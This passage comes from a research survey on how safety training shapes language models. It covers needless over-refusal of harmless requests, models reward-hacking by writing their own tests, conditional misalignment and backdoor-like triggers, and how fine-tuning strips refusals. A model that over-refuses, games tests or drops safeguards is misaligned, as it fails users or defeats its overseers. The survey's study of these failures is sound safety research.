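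They call this conditional misalignment, because the broad misbehavior survives but appears only with a cue from the training data. A model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave some to questions that mentioned fishing or the sea. When the question was about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on harmless data worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction.

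Inoculation prompting leaves similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. When tested with the instruction, the inoculated models said so nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behavior at substantial rates.

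*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a newer variant that uses an invented token and found the same weakness. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still produced misaligned answers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behavior when their activations are closer to those under the training instruction, and this closeness is a better predictor than similarity of wording alone. This fits Li and colleagues' account, in which closeness to the training data determines how far a behavior spreads.

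### The role of the chat template

Software puts each user message to a chat model in a template. An optional system prompt, which varies between conversations, comes before the message. A header that is the same in every conversation comes after it and marks the start of the assistant's turn. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a behavior spreads when training changes what the model does in its default role, and stays narrow when training changes a role tied to a particular system prompt.

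Researchers fine-tuned two models on four behaviors, including cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the narrower the learned behavior tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports a consistent result, that training on misaligned chats under strange system prompts produced narrow rather than broad misalignment.

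Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of a fine-tuned model's activations with those from before fine-tuning. Replacing activations at the assistant header removed more of the effect for behaviors that had spread widely, while replacing them at the system prompt removed more for narrow behaviors. A behavior attached to the header can appear in any conversation, because every conversation includes the header.

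This suggests placing the KL penalty on the default prompt, even when the fine-tuning examples use a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning on coding problems where a model could cheat by writing its own test. The table gives results under the system prompt used in training.

| Method | Problems solved | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0% | 0.0% |
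| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but the penalty applied under the default prompt kept most of the improvement. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the difference in problems solved is only suggestive. The difference in cheating between the penalties and the other methods is far larger than that variation.

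With ordinary fine-tuning on examples of cheating, the same penalty largely confined the behavior to the training prompt. A Llama model still cheated 86.7% of the time under that prompt, while its average rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. This is useful when the developer wants a behavior in only one setting, but if the behavior is harmful, the result is close to a backdoor triggered by the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty made deliberately planted backdoors more specific to their triggers.

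### From adding a behavior to removing one

Soligo and colleagues measured what happens when training adds a behavior. The closest evidence on removing one comes from *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues used unlearning to reduce refusals on one subject at a time. The behavior they removed was a safeguard, but the experiment still shows whether removing a narrow behavior changes others.

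Suppressing refusals on one subject often reduced refusals on others. Targeting general safety in a Mistral model cut refusals of prompts about bias from 96.5% to 39.5% and of cybersecurity prompts from 67% to 10%, while the model's MMLU score dropped by only about one point. Targeting cybersecurity did less damage elsewhere. In a Qwen model, it reduced refusals on general safety from 98% to 91%. This pattern matches the overlap between subjects in the Mistral model before the change, where the internal representation of safety overlapped with those of most other subjects, while that of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety.

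Adding a preserve term with examples from the affected subjects helped some subjects more than others. In the Mistral model, it fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but raised refusals on bias to only 56.5%. As with narrow fine-tuning, the broad change was easy to produce, and preventing it required examples of the behavior to be preserved.

The comparison is weaker for facts. Refusals on different subjects seem to share a mechanism, and bad advice on different subjects seems to draw on a common character, but these experiments don't show that 25 facts about the Challenger disaster belong to a similarly broad disposition. Peleg and colleagues removed those facts from Llama with almost no loss on questions about what it should retain, once the examples clearly distinguished what to remove from what to keep.

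The gate argument also depends on the loss. Refusal training uses cross-entropy, so failing to refuse a single harmful example can produce a very large loss, and a model that refuses too much avoids that loss unless the retain set penalizes it. Under NPO with β = 1, a forget example whose probability has not changed has a loss of only 2 log 2, or about 1.4, compared with 6.9 for a miss in the medical illustration. NPO's bounded loss therefore pushes the model less strongly away from an imperfect gate.

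Soligo and colleagues' models returned to the broad solution because training on the bad medical advice continued without the penalty. A developer who has finished suppressing a behavior normally stops training on the forget set, so this result does not imply that a narrow removal will reverse itself. Later training on other data can affect the model in different ways, and even harmless data can weaken refusals.

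## What a model learns from refusal training

Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Cross-entropy on the refusals acts as the suppress term, and the ordinary examples serve as the retain set. The second stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, a second model trained on human judgments scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. DPO trains directly on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers, without scores. For a harmful request, the refusal is the wanted answer.

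After both stages, a model can refuse almost every harmful request in a standard test. But much of the change is in the opening words of the answer, and some of the cues that trigger those words are unrelated to harm.

### A few hundred refusals

The first stage needs few refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of which were refusals. Without these safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the answers substantially less harmful, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

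The benchmarks did not detect a serious side effect. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind.

Refusals could also generalize too little. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on such instructions, even though the two training sets contained the same requests in different forms.

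### Refusals a few tokens deep

To find out what refusal training changes, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. At each position k in an answer, they computed

D(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

where x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π stands for a model's next-token probabilities. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training.

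The opening words of a reply largely determine what follows. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who open this way rarely go on to help. Training can therefore produce refusals simply by making the opening more likely.

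Suppose a base model starts to comply with 70% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. It then gives a complete harmful answer to 63% of the requests. If training cuts the rate of starting to 1% and leaves the rate of finishing unchanged, the total drops to 0.9%. A test that only counts harmful answers would show a near-perfect result, although the model is as likely as before to finish an answer it has started.

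Neither stage of training does much to correct this. The example refusals that people write don't normally begin with half of a harmful answer. RLHF scores answers that the model writes itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalize.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to write the missing examples. In half of the training cases, the refusal came immediately. In the other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. Peleg and colleagues later used the same idea to stop a model from completing facts it was supposed to forget. Qi and colleagues added this training to the finished Llama chat model, because Meta had not published its own training procedure. The table gives harmful-compliance rates before and after:

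| Test | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarially chosen prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, with little loss of general helpfulness. The first two rows are the least surprising, because they test almost exactly what the new examples trained the model to do. The last two rows are better evidence that depth helps in general, although the improvement against adversarial prompts was much smaller.

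*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in preference training. It measures how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Standard DPO still had some effect on these later tokens, so "shallow" means only that most of the change occurs early in the answer.

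A model may already have the information it needs to refuse partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat template's assistant header partway through answers. The model's internal states at the header separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer. The states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. If the model does have the information, part of the problem is that it does not affect the next token, which would help explain why a few hundred examples were enough to teach models to refuse deeper into an answer. Other researchers have found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations.

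### How harmless words become grounds for refusal

Deeper refusals still have to appear on the right requests. For example, the training data may pair a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Asking for help, making a video and promoting a product are all harmless, but the loss does not indicate which part of the request justified the refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues refusal triggers. Unlike backdoor triggers, they are not planted on purpose.

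To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. One request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. They also made looser versions that dropped some of the original details. Then they took a Llama 3 model whose refusals someone had removed, gave it refusal training, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests:

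| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rewrite of a harmful training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loose rewrite with details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, the ordinary requests had four times the weight of the refusals, but the model still refused most of the close rewrites. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training requests, as expected if the model had learned the harmless cues. Evidence from internal states supports the same explanation. In the internal states of a refusal-trained Llama 2 model, the ordinary user requests it rejected were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered.

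The proposed fix uses the rewrites as the retain set and pairs them with helpful answers. The model then sees the same harmless cues with both a refusal and an answer, so only the harmful intent distinguishes them. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, again using the Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before training | Alpaca retain set | Trigger-matched retain set |
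|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, general user requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusals, grade-school math problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, difficult harmless lookalikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful-compliance rate on SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but refusals stayed above their starting level in every row. The harmful-compliance rate on SorryBench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, also rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser rewrites, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%, while harmful compliance fell to about 4%. A model that refuses anything resembling its training requests also refuses some harmful requests that a more precise model would answer.

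The Alpaca results look suspiciously bad. Bianchi and colleagues mixed up to 2,000 safety examples with data from the same source and found no loss of general quality, whereas the model trained with Alpaca here refused nearly every math problem. If that run was poorly tuned, the table exaggerates the benefit of matching. The paper's version with reinforcement learning may be a fairer comparison, since the model trained with Alpaca refused no math problems there. Matched examples cut refusals of the harmless counterparts from 67% to 18%, but harmful compliance on SorryBench roughly tripled, from 8.2% to 25.3%. Both measures rely on keywords such as "Sorry", so they can miss refusals that are worded differently.

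Training a model to refuse later in an answer doesn't teach it to recognize harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 with their version of Qi and colleagues' method, using Alpaca as the retain set, the model refused 92% of the harmless counterparts to harmful requests, up from 56%. Matched examples lowered this to 39%. The two goals therefore require different examples, much as unlearning requires retain questions close to the facts it removes.

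### Over-refusal in 2026 models

Leading developers now report their over-refusal rates, which are very low, alongside their results on harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful requests and for sensitive but acceptable ones, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model through its API without a system prompt, and again on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

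| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, website | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

For every model, the website's system prompt made responses to harmful requests safer and needless refusals more common. The tradeoff is far better than in 2023, at least on these prompts. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt made almost 5% of responses to harmful requests harmless instead of harmful, and caused needless refusals of another 0.34% of acceptable requests. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Bianchi and colleagues, who chose harmless prompts because they resembled harmful ones.

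Fable 5.1 also gave fewer harmless responses through the API than the older models. Much of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many discouraged drug use. Still, they show that an opening refusal doesn't guarantee a harmless answer from Fable 5.1, though it nearly did for the base models in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

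Two other reports give mixed evidence on whether developers can improve both measures at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. The card mainly measures "safe completion", meaning whether a response stays within the safety policy, so a model can score well by helping with the acceptable part of a request. In cybersecurity-related coding tests, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

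The refusal rates that users see can be much higher, because developers put separate classifiers around their models to block certain subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. Each group of three prompts covered the same task with proteins at different levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models were especially likely to refuse, but 99.8% of those refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues attribute them mainly to the system through which users reach the models, rather than to the models' weights.

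Grok 4.20 separated risky prompts from benign ones best but ranked only seventh in refusal rate, so a higher refusal rate did not mean better judgment. Developers can also adjust classifiers without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology. Such a change can greatly affect how much a model appears to over-refuse without changing what it learned in refusal training.

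### Restoring refusals to a model that had lost them

Further training can weaken refusals, and people can remove them deliberately. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) tested whether an AI agent could restore them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol one graphics processor and a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote training conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, studied the results and tried again. Each attempt started with a fresh LoRA adapter, so the agent could improve the results only by designing better training data.

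The agent could test its attempts any number of times on 338 development questions, but it could not use the 337 holdout questions until it had chosen a final version. Both sets drew on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests. A combined score rewarded avoiding harmful help and needless refusals, giving valid reasons, and offering acceptable help. Skye and Eam also set limits that a high score could not override. One limit ruled out any version that raised needless refusals by more than five percentage points.

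The version the agent chose had trained on 1,098 different conversations, many of them repeated. In one, a user asks for a message falsely telling a client that a repair is finished. The assistant declines and offers to write an honest update, which the user then requests and receives. Putting an acceptable request right next to an unacceptable one teaches the model where the boundary is.

Another OpenAI model judged each holdout answer three times:

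| Holdout result | Official Gemma release | Refusals removed | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Judgments of needless refusal | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The agent restored the refusals almost completely, and the restored model gave less harmful help than Google's official release. But needless refusals rose by 7.2 points, exceeding the five-point limit, and were about three times as common as in the official release. The restored model is still well ahead on the combined score, which obscures this increase.

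The limit had held on the development questions. When an agent picks the best of many attempts on one set of questions, the chosen attempt does well partly because it happens to suit those questions, so some decline on new ones is normal. The sample was also small. The 348 judgments cover only 116 harmless questions, and as few as nine questions could account for all 25 needless refusals.

The 7.2% estimate is probably too high for ordinary use, because the harmless questions were designed to provoke needless refusals. But the experiment may understate the side effects in other ways. Skye and Eam did not report whether the restored model became worse at mathematics, coding or other general tasks, and the holdout questions came from the same two collections as the development questions. Gemma had also learned to refuse before, so restoring its refusals may have been easier than teaching them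 to a model for the first time.

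## Why later fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers often train a finished chat model further for a task of their own, such as answering customers' questions. Even when the new data is harmless, this training can make the model answer requests it had been trained to refuse, and it usually weakens the model's refusals far more than its general ability.

### What a hundred harmless examples can do

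Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how fine-tuning weakens refusals in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model as released, and again after extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests. After the extra training, the models complied with 0% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI set. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions.

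| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
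| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

A different public dataset gave similar results, and so did a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO.

Guo and colleagues compared refusals with another recently learned skill by training separate copies of Llama and Qwen on science exam questions and then on the same kind of harmless data. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 10%, roughly the average for the two models.

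The contrast is clearest in Qwen, which, with 256 extra refusals, lost three points on MMLU while its harmful compliance rose by 72 points. Llama lost 14 points on MMLU, a third of its margin over random guessing, so the harmless training also considerably damaged its general ability.

However, refusal rates and exam scores are not fully comparable. Refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer, so a modest shift in the probabilities of those words can turn most refusals into compliance. On an exam, a model can become less sure of many answers and still pick the right ones. The internal change may therefore be smaller than the drop in refusals suggests.

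### The pull of the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakening of refusals to the small amount of data used in refusal training, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The paper calls a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior under further training "elasticity."

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Such a program gives likelier tokens shorter codes, ideally −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about ten. Lowering the cross-entropy loss on a dataset therefore compresses it better. The compression rate γ is the compressed length divided by the original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalized rate

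Γ = log M − γ

where M is the number of possible answers in a simplified, cut-off version of the dataset.

Let D₁ be the large pretraining dataset, D₂ the small alignment dataset and D₃ the data for later fine-tuning. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. When k is very large and l very small, the elasticity theorem states that

dΓ₂/dl = Θ(k · dΓ₁/dl)

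where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, as the later dataset grows, the rate for the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 million of alignment, k is a million. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem describes the size of the change more clearly than its direction. Under the theorem, both normalized rates rise as the amount of later data grows. Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as worse compression, but by their formula a higher Γ means better compression.

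The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets mixed together, and that the probabilities in each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. In practice, a model learns the datasets one after another, and the latest one has far more influence than its size implies. For example, 256 refusals were enough to reduce Llama's harmful compliance from 6.2% to 0%, even though they would be a negligible share of a mixture containing trillions of tokens.

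Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, "resistance", is that a fine-tuned model moves back toward its pretrained state more easily than it moves further away. They saved copies of a model at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and the reverse. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Another possible explanation is that the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

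The second prediction, "rebound", is that a model with more alignment training loses its effects faster when later fine-tuning opposes it. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they became unsafe faster when trained on a small number of unsafe examples. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. It also appeared when models learned to write negative film reviews and then positive ones, so it is not specific to safety. These tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they are weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data.

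Guo and colleagues' results with harmless fine-tuning data give a rough idea of how much extra alignment data helps. Increasing the number of extra refusals about 40-fold lowered compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning from 85.7% to 59.6% in Llama, and from 72.4% to 67.5% in Qwen. The benefit was much less than proportional to the added data. Some backdoors planted with small datasets also survive later fine-tuning, so the amount of data can't be the only factor.

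Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different parts of a harmless dataset and measured how far each resulting model was from the pretrained and aligned models. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to the pretrained model than training on examples with moderate gradients did (a KL divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from the aligned one (0.14 against 0.06). Harmless data can therefore move a model back toward its pretrained behavior. But the examples with large gradients mostly had very short answers, whereas aligned models write long ones, so part of this movement may be a change of style.

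### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless fine-tuning at first almost entirely misses the directions in weight space that refusals depend on, but that the path of training then bends toward them. The initial miss is expected because refusals seem to depend on only a small number of the billions of directions. If 100 directions out of 8 billion matter, a random step puts on average only one part in 80 million of its squared length into them.

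Their derivation has two parts. The first gives the cost of moving in a sensitive direction. Let θ* be the weights of the aligned model and Δ the change since then. Measure the damage by the KL divergence between the aligned and the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests. This is zero at θ* and never negative, so it has no first-order term, and for small changes

damage ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ causes damage of ½λs², so moving twice as far causes four times the damage.

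The second part gives the distance moved. Let v be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ* and H its curvature matrix. After a short time t of gradient descent in very small steps, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t v + ½ t² H v

The first term continues in the initial direction, and the second describes how the path bends. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector along the sensitive directions. If the initial gradient has no such part, then Pv = 0 and the movement that matters is ½ t² P H v, which grows with the square of time. Putting this into the formula for damage gives

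damage ≈ ⅛ γ² t⁴, with γ = |F^½ P H v|

This γ measures how strongly the path bends toward the sensitive directions and is unrelated to compression. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 2⁴ = 16.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Increasing weight a improves the task without affecting refusals, which depend only on weight b. Let the task loss be −a + 0.2ab and the damage to refusals 50b², with both weights starting at zero. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only a. As a grows, the gradient for b, which is 0.2a, becomes positive, and training pushes b down. After training for time t, a is approximately t and b is approximately −0.1t², so the damage is about 0.5t⁴. At t = 0.5 the damage is only 0.03, and a developer who checked then would see almost nothing wrong, but it reaches 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

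The law assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to harmful requests, that a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, and that γ is not zero. If the initial gradient overlaps somewhat with the sensitive directions, the damage at first grows with the square of time. The law describes only the early part of a training run, and it assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use optimizers that rescale each step.

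The proof also has a gap. The formula for damage leaves out an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the stated bound does not guarantee any damage. If the initial gradient had exactly no effect on refusals, the t³ part would vanish, because a divergence cannot be negative on either side of its minimum. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain, and they could partly cancel the t⁴ term in the law.

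Springer and colleagues' experiments test the law's assumptions more than its fourth power, because none of them measured how the damage grew with time. They found that a few directions did dominate the Fisher matrix in small Qwen and Llama models. They also multiplied the weight changes from seven fine-tuning runs by this matrix to get an overlap score. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for data that made models more harmful, with one exception among the seven datasets. After training with LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Developers can't use the score to predict harm before training, because calculating it requires the finished weight changes.

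### A change near the output

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts what they call "output routing", the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal. Their evidence comes from measurements of curvature, from the model's internal activity and from attempts to restore refusals.

Researchers computed Fisher matrices separately for each part of the network, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the model before extra refusal training, the top directions accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27.1% for science answers, so refusals depended on fewer directions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%.

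After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose to 11.2 times its previous value in the last layer. In a model trained on the science questions, the same kind of fine-tuning raised the last layer's sharpness for those answers to only 1.2 times. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training makes the final step of refusing fragile but leaves the final step of answering science questions mostly unaffected.

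To see what the model computes, researchers converted the activations at each layer into next-token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher. The model still produced a signal to refuse, but the signal to comply was stronger.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the aligned model's, one layer at a time, just before the first word of the answer. Doing this at the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin in favor of refusing. Replacing the last layer's activations would restore most of the margin wherever the damage was, because they contain the results of every earlier layer and are followed only by a final rescaling and the conversion to logits. The replacements at earlier layers are more informative.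 They restored less, which suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

Refusals also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to recognize harmful requests from scratch, so this is good evidence that much of the earlier learning survived. However, a model that refused everything would also score 0% on a test that included only harmful requests.

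Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals. Guo and colleagues take this as a further sign that the knowledge survived. But Qi and colleagues got an even larger reduction in base models that had never had refusal training, so the effect does not depend on anything refusal training left behind.

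### Sharp or flat?

The accounts disagree about the shape of the region around an aligned model's weights. Springer and colleagues assume that the damage to refusals rises steeply in a few directions. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training made the region flatter, lowering the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Bach and colleagues use the idea of a "safety basin", in which refusals survive small random changes to the weights but collapse abruptly at the edge.

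A basin can have a few steep directions, because random changes mostly miss them. That does not explain Guo and colleagues' result, since the largest eigenvalue measures how steep the steepest direction is.

The model's confidence may explain much of the change in measured curvature. Suppose a model either refuses, with probability p, or complies. The squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the gap between the two logits is (1 − p)², which is 0.01 when p is 90% and 0.0001 when p is 99%. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the measured curvature a hundredfold, even if the weights control the logits exactly as before. When fine-tuning makes the model less certain, the curvature rises again, so some of the added sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. However, lower confidence alone would tend to raise the curvature in every layer,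 and the middle layers became flatter.

The same example shows why a flat region may not be safe. With a logit gap of 4.6, the model refuses 99% of the time. If training lowers the gap in three steps of 2.3, the refusal rate falls to 91%, then 50%, then 9%. The first drop is small, so it gives little warning of the two much larger drops that follow.

Researchers could settle the question by comparing models that are equally likely to refuse, or by measuring how much a given change in the weights changes the logits. If aligned models were still flatter by those measures, Guo and colleagues would be right. To test the fourth-power law, researchers could measure the damage repeatedly early in fine-tuning and plot it against time on logarithmic scales. A slope of 4 would support the law, while a slope of 2 would mean that training moved the weights in the sensitive directions from the start.

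### Do the gradients have to conflict?

According to an older explanation, fine-tuning weakens refusals because of a minority of harmless examples whose gradients work against refusing. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to rank Alpaca examples by how much they conflict with refusals, then fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that conflict least.

| Extra refusals before fine-tuning | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
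|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The figures are the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with. Choosing examples with little conflict usually reduced the damage, but the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict worsens the loss of refusals but is not necessary for it.

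Conflict seems to matter more in other models. In the smaller Llama model that Springer and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the harmfulness score from 1.11 to 1.76 on a scale of 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data raised it to 3.70.

Both methods also rank examples before fine-tuning starts, so they can't rule out conflict that develops later. In the two-weight example, the gradients don't conflict at the start, because the damage to refusals is at its minimum and has zero gradient. Once b has moved, reducing the task loss requires lowering b, while repairing refusals requires raising it. Springer and colleagues' account is therefore largely about conflict that appears during training.

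*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) reports interference that grew as training went on. The paper identifies a small set of activation directions that produce refusals. During fine-tuning, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, the directions shifted, and more of the training signal fell along them. These results are hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' view that the internal signals stay intact. But they come from training on harmful examples, which directly oppose refusals, so each description could be right for the kind of data it was based on.

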